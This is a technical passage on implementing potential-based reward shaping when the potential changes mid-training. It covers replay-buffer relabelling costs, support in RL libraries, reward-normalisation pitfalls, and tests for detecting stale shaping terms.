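The pseudocode computes shaping terms each time the learner draws a batch. A system could instead relabel the whole buffer after each revision and reuse the results until the next revision.

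With VLM-PBRS's settings (a buffer of 200,000 transitions and a revision every 4,000 steps), a million-step run needs 250 relabelling passes. Consecutive transitions share a state, so each pass takes about one evaluation per record, or at most about 50 million in total. Computing the shaping rewards at sampling time takes two evaluations per record drawn, or about a billion in total with batches of 512 and one update per step. At 100,000 evaluations a second, relabelling would take about 8 minutes and computing at sampling time would take nearly three hours.

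The comparison depends on how often the potential changes. For a buffer of N records, batches of B and one update per step, relabelling takes less compute if changes are more than N/(2B) steps apart. This threshold is about 195 steps in the example, and about 1,950 with Stable-Baselines3's default buffer of a million records and batches of 256. Relabelling is impractical if the potential changes at every update, as in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*.

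If the learner keeps training during a relabelling pass, its batches mix relabelled records with old ones. The program can avoid this by writing the new shaping terms into a second array and switching to it once it is complete. For 200,000 records, the array takes less than a megabyte of memory.

A third option is to save each shaping term with its version number when the learner first draws the record, and recompute it only if the number is out of date. With the settings above, this requires at most about 100 million evaluations. Saving the terms brings old potential values back into the buffer, so the program must replace both terms and the version number together.

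### What current libraries offer

The closest match to this design is a library from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley, which *imitation* (2022) introduced. The library implements seven algorithms for learning rewards or imitating behaviour. Its *Developer Guide* describes a ReplayBufferRewardWrapper, which labels stored transitions using a user-supplied reward function when the learner samples them, so old labels are not reused. Another class, ShapedRewardNet, adds potential-based shaping to a base reward and takes the state, the next state and an end-of-episode flag in one call.

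The two classes together come close to the pseudocode but leave the designer some work. The reward function receives the state, action, next state and flag, but not the stored task reward, because the library mainly serves tasks where the reward is learned. A designer whose task reward comes from a simulator would have to extend the wrapper. The shaping class also has its own discount factor, which defaults to 0.99 in the ready-made version, as it does in Stable-Baselines3's learners. If the designer lowers only the learner's discount to 0.9, every arrival in a state leaves a bonus of 0.09 times that state's potential.

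Stable-Baselines3 stores rewards as they were before its normalisation wrapper rescaled them. This is good practice, but if a shaping wrapper sits inside the normalisation wrapper, the stored reward already includes the shaping term and is not the task reward.

TorchRL, PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, provides *StalenessAwareSampler* to handle outdated data in asynchronous training. The sampler compares the policy version in each record with the learner's current version. It can exclude records that are too many versions old, and by default it samples the rest with a weight of 1/(age + 1). It tracks the policy version, which can stay the same when a potential changes or change when the potential does not.

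The user can point the sampler at a different field, such as the potential version in the pseudocode. The learner's version number must then also count revisions of the potential, not training steps as in the documentation's example. A maximum age of zero would exclude every record from before the latest revision, which amounts to flushing the buffer. Weighting alone is less reliable, because the sampler never recomputes a reward. In the earlier buffer, 90% of the finish records come from the old potential of 0.5, and 90% of the cutting-short records come from the new one of 0.2. If the old potential is one version behind, the weighted averages are 0.55 for finishing and 0.58 for cutting short, which is still the wrong order. If it is ten versions behind, they are 0.67 and 0.60, which is the correct order.

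Some training code takes a simpler approach and clears the buffer. A GitHub code review for DI-engine, another reinforcement learning library, shows a loop that does this at fixed intervals while a reward model trains alongside the agent.

### Running reward normalisation

Many programs divide rewards by a running estimate of their spread, so that the critic trains on numbers of a manageable size. This scaling can break the cancellation even if the potential never changes.

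The wrapper in Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_normalize* keeps a running discounted sum of rewards, divides each reward by the standard deviation σ of that sum, and clips the result to between −10 and 10. Because σ changes as the agent learns, a buffer of normalised rewards contains rewards shaped by many versions of the potential Φ/σ. The division would be harmless if σ were constant, since it would scale every reward by the same positive number and Φ/σ would be a fixed potential.

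Shaping makes this problem worse. In the one-state example without shaping, the stored rewards for the two exits are 1 and 0.8, and they end up in the wrong order only if their values of σ differ by more than 25%. With a potential of 5, the shaped rewards are −4 and −4.2, and a difference of just over 5% is enough.

Clipping can erase the difference between two rewards even when σ has settled. If the agent always ends the episode immediately, its shaped returns are all −4 or −4.2, so their standard deviation is at most 0.1. The wrapper divides by this standard deviation without first subtracting the mean, which gives −40 or lower for both exits. It then clips both to −10, so the learner receives the same reward for either exit.

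Gymnasium, a standard library of environments and wrappers, has a similar tool without the clipping. According to its documentation, the scaling is wrong if the wrapper is new or the policy has changed recently. With separate actors, each wrapper would also keep its own estimate, so two actors could assign different rewards to the same transition.

As with potentials, the remedy is to store the unnormalised task reward in the buffer and have the learner apply one value of σ to the whole batch when it computes the target. Gymnasium's wrapper has a switch that lets a program freeze σ between revisions of the potential. Changing σ still moves the critic's target, as revising the potential does. The learner should also not clip the shaped reward.

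Bahrpeyma suggests monitoring the task reward and the shaping term separately, and perhaps normalising them separately, but regards this as an implementation choice, not a condition for policy invariance. That is correct if one scale applies to everything the critic learns from, but not if records in the buffer contain different scales.

### Summing along stored paths

The literature on changing potentials does not set out tests for mixed versions, so the expected results below come from the formulas.

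The most direct check is to go through a stored episode in order, subtract the task rewards from the rewards exactly as the learner receives them, and sum the discounted differences. The total should equal γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where Φ(s_T) is zero if the episode reached a terminal state. Any discrepancy is the leftover term in the general identity.

Repeating the sum from each later state shows where the potentials do not match. On the path through A, B and C, when the program computes both terms afresh at each step, the leftover is −1.71 from A, −0.9 from B and zero from C, so there was a mismatch in the potentials at both B and C.

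A program can detect stale shaping rewards by comparing their sum over an episode with the value given by the current potentials. If it used the old potentials instead, it would miss the error in an episode that an actor wrote entirely under one old version, because those rewards still telescope. The program should also repeat the comparison from every state in the episode, since the sum from the first state can match if that state's potential never changed. If all the sums match, every shaping term on the path is correct. The critic's values may still reflect older potentials, which a check on rewards can't detect.

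### Adding a constant in mid-training

Another check is to add a constant to every non-terminal potential during training and see how the rewards of the same stored transitions change. The table gives the changes for a constant of 1 and γ = 0.99.

| What the program does | Ordinary step | Step that ends the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Refreshes both terms | −0.01 | −1 |
| Refreshes neither term | 0 | 0 |
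| Refreshes only the arrival term | +0.99 | 0 |
| Refreshes only the departure term | −1 | −1 |
| Refreshes both, but gives endings a potential | −0.01 | −0.01 |

Adding a constant to every potential exposes some faults within one batch, because each changes the shaping terms in its own pattern. But the constant is the same for every state and goal, so the test passes even if the program looks up the wrong state or uses two different goals. Adding a known random offset to the potential for each combination of state and goal would expose these faults. The shaping term should then change by γ times the next state's offset, minus the current state's offset, with both offsets taken for the same goal.

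The test can include the critic. If the program also subtracts the constant from the outputs of the critic and the target network, every prediction error should stay the same, apart from rounding. If a program sets the arrival potential to zero at a time limit but keeps the critic's estimate, the prediction error there would change by −0.99.

Leaving the critic alone and watching for a drop in performance is less informative, because the critic lags after the shift even in a correct system. Bahrpeyma also notes that the offset changes the size of early rewards, and cites experiments in which it affected how well neural networks learned. A temporary drop therefore does not prove that the potentials are mismatched.

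### Counting versions by action

A system that stores shaped rewards can use its version tags to check whether different actions have different mixes of old and new rewards. For each state, or group of similar states, it counts the records of each action under each version. The counts are a clear warning if, for example, finishing has 90 old records and 10 new ones while cutting short has 10 old and 90 new.

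Totals over the whole buffer can hide the problem. Finishing might have mostly old records in one state and mostly new ones in another, so the overall mix would look even. If the learner uses prioritized sampling, the program should count the records the learner draws, because their mix may differ from the stored one. For continuous actions, a designer could train two small classifiers to predict a record's version, one from the state alone and the other from the state and action. If the second is more accurate, the mix depends on the action.

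The count can raise false alarms, because different mixes of versions are harmless if the versions assign nearly the same values. It also doesn't detect when only one term of the shaping reward has been recomputed, which can do harm even if the mixes are equal.

### Tiny tasks with known answers

The Stable-Baselines3 documentation advises looking for signs of learning on toy problems before moving to harder ones. For shaping, the toy problem should be one where a mismatch would change the learned policy. The one-state and two-state examples do this with γ = 0.9 and a potential that rises from 0.2 to 0.4 during training. The designer needs both examples because each one-term error changes the policy in only one of them.

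A test for stale rewards needs a buffer in which different actions were recorded under different potentials. The designer can record finishing only while the potential is 0.5, and waiting and cutting short only after it has fallen to 0.2. A correct program then learns values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for finishing, waiting and cutting short, while a program that keeps the stored rewards learns 0.5, 0.52 and 0.6. Comparing these values as well as the chosen action also catches faults too small to change the policy. If the potential were revised by only 0.05, for instance, every faulty program would still choose the right action in these examples.

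A test with a small table in a single process can't reveal delays between actors and a learner, or errors in matching images to transitions. The designer should run the test through as much of the real training code as possible, including the real buffer and at least two actors that receive new potentials at different times.

### Evaluating on the task reward

The task return is a better measure of progress than the shaped return, which changes whenever the potential of the starting state does, even if the agent behaves exactly as before. The Stable-Baselines3 documentation recommends testing the agent at regular intervals in a separate environment and averaging over 5 to 20 episodes. It also warns that the library's evaluation function reports the reward as modified by any wrappers. To measure the original reward, the user has to place the library's monitoring wrapper inside the others.

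Bahrpeyma recommends tracking the task return alongside the shaped return throughout training. A shaped return that rises while the task return falls suggests that the agent is exploiting the shaping. But a good task return does not show that the potentials match, because some faults bias the agent toward the right action.

A bad task return doesn't show the cause either. Bahrpeyma also recommends a test in which the potential is frozen, which can help narrow it down. If the agent recovers soon after the freeze, the critic's lag was probably the cause. If it recovers only after the program also recomputes or clears the stored rewards, the fault was probably in the buffer.
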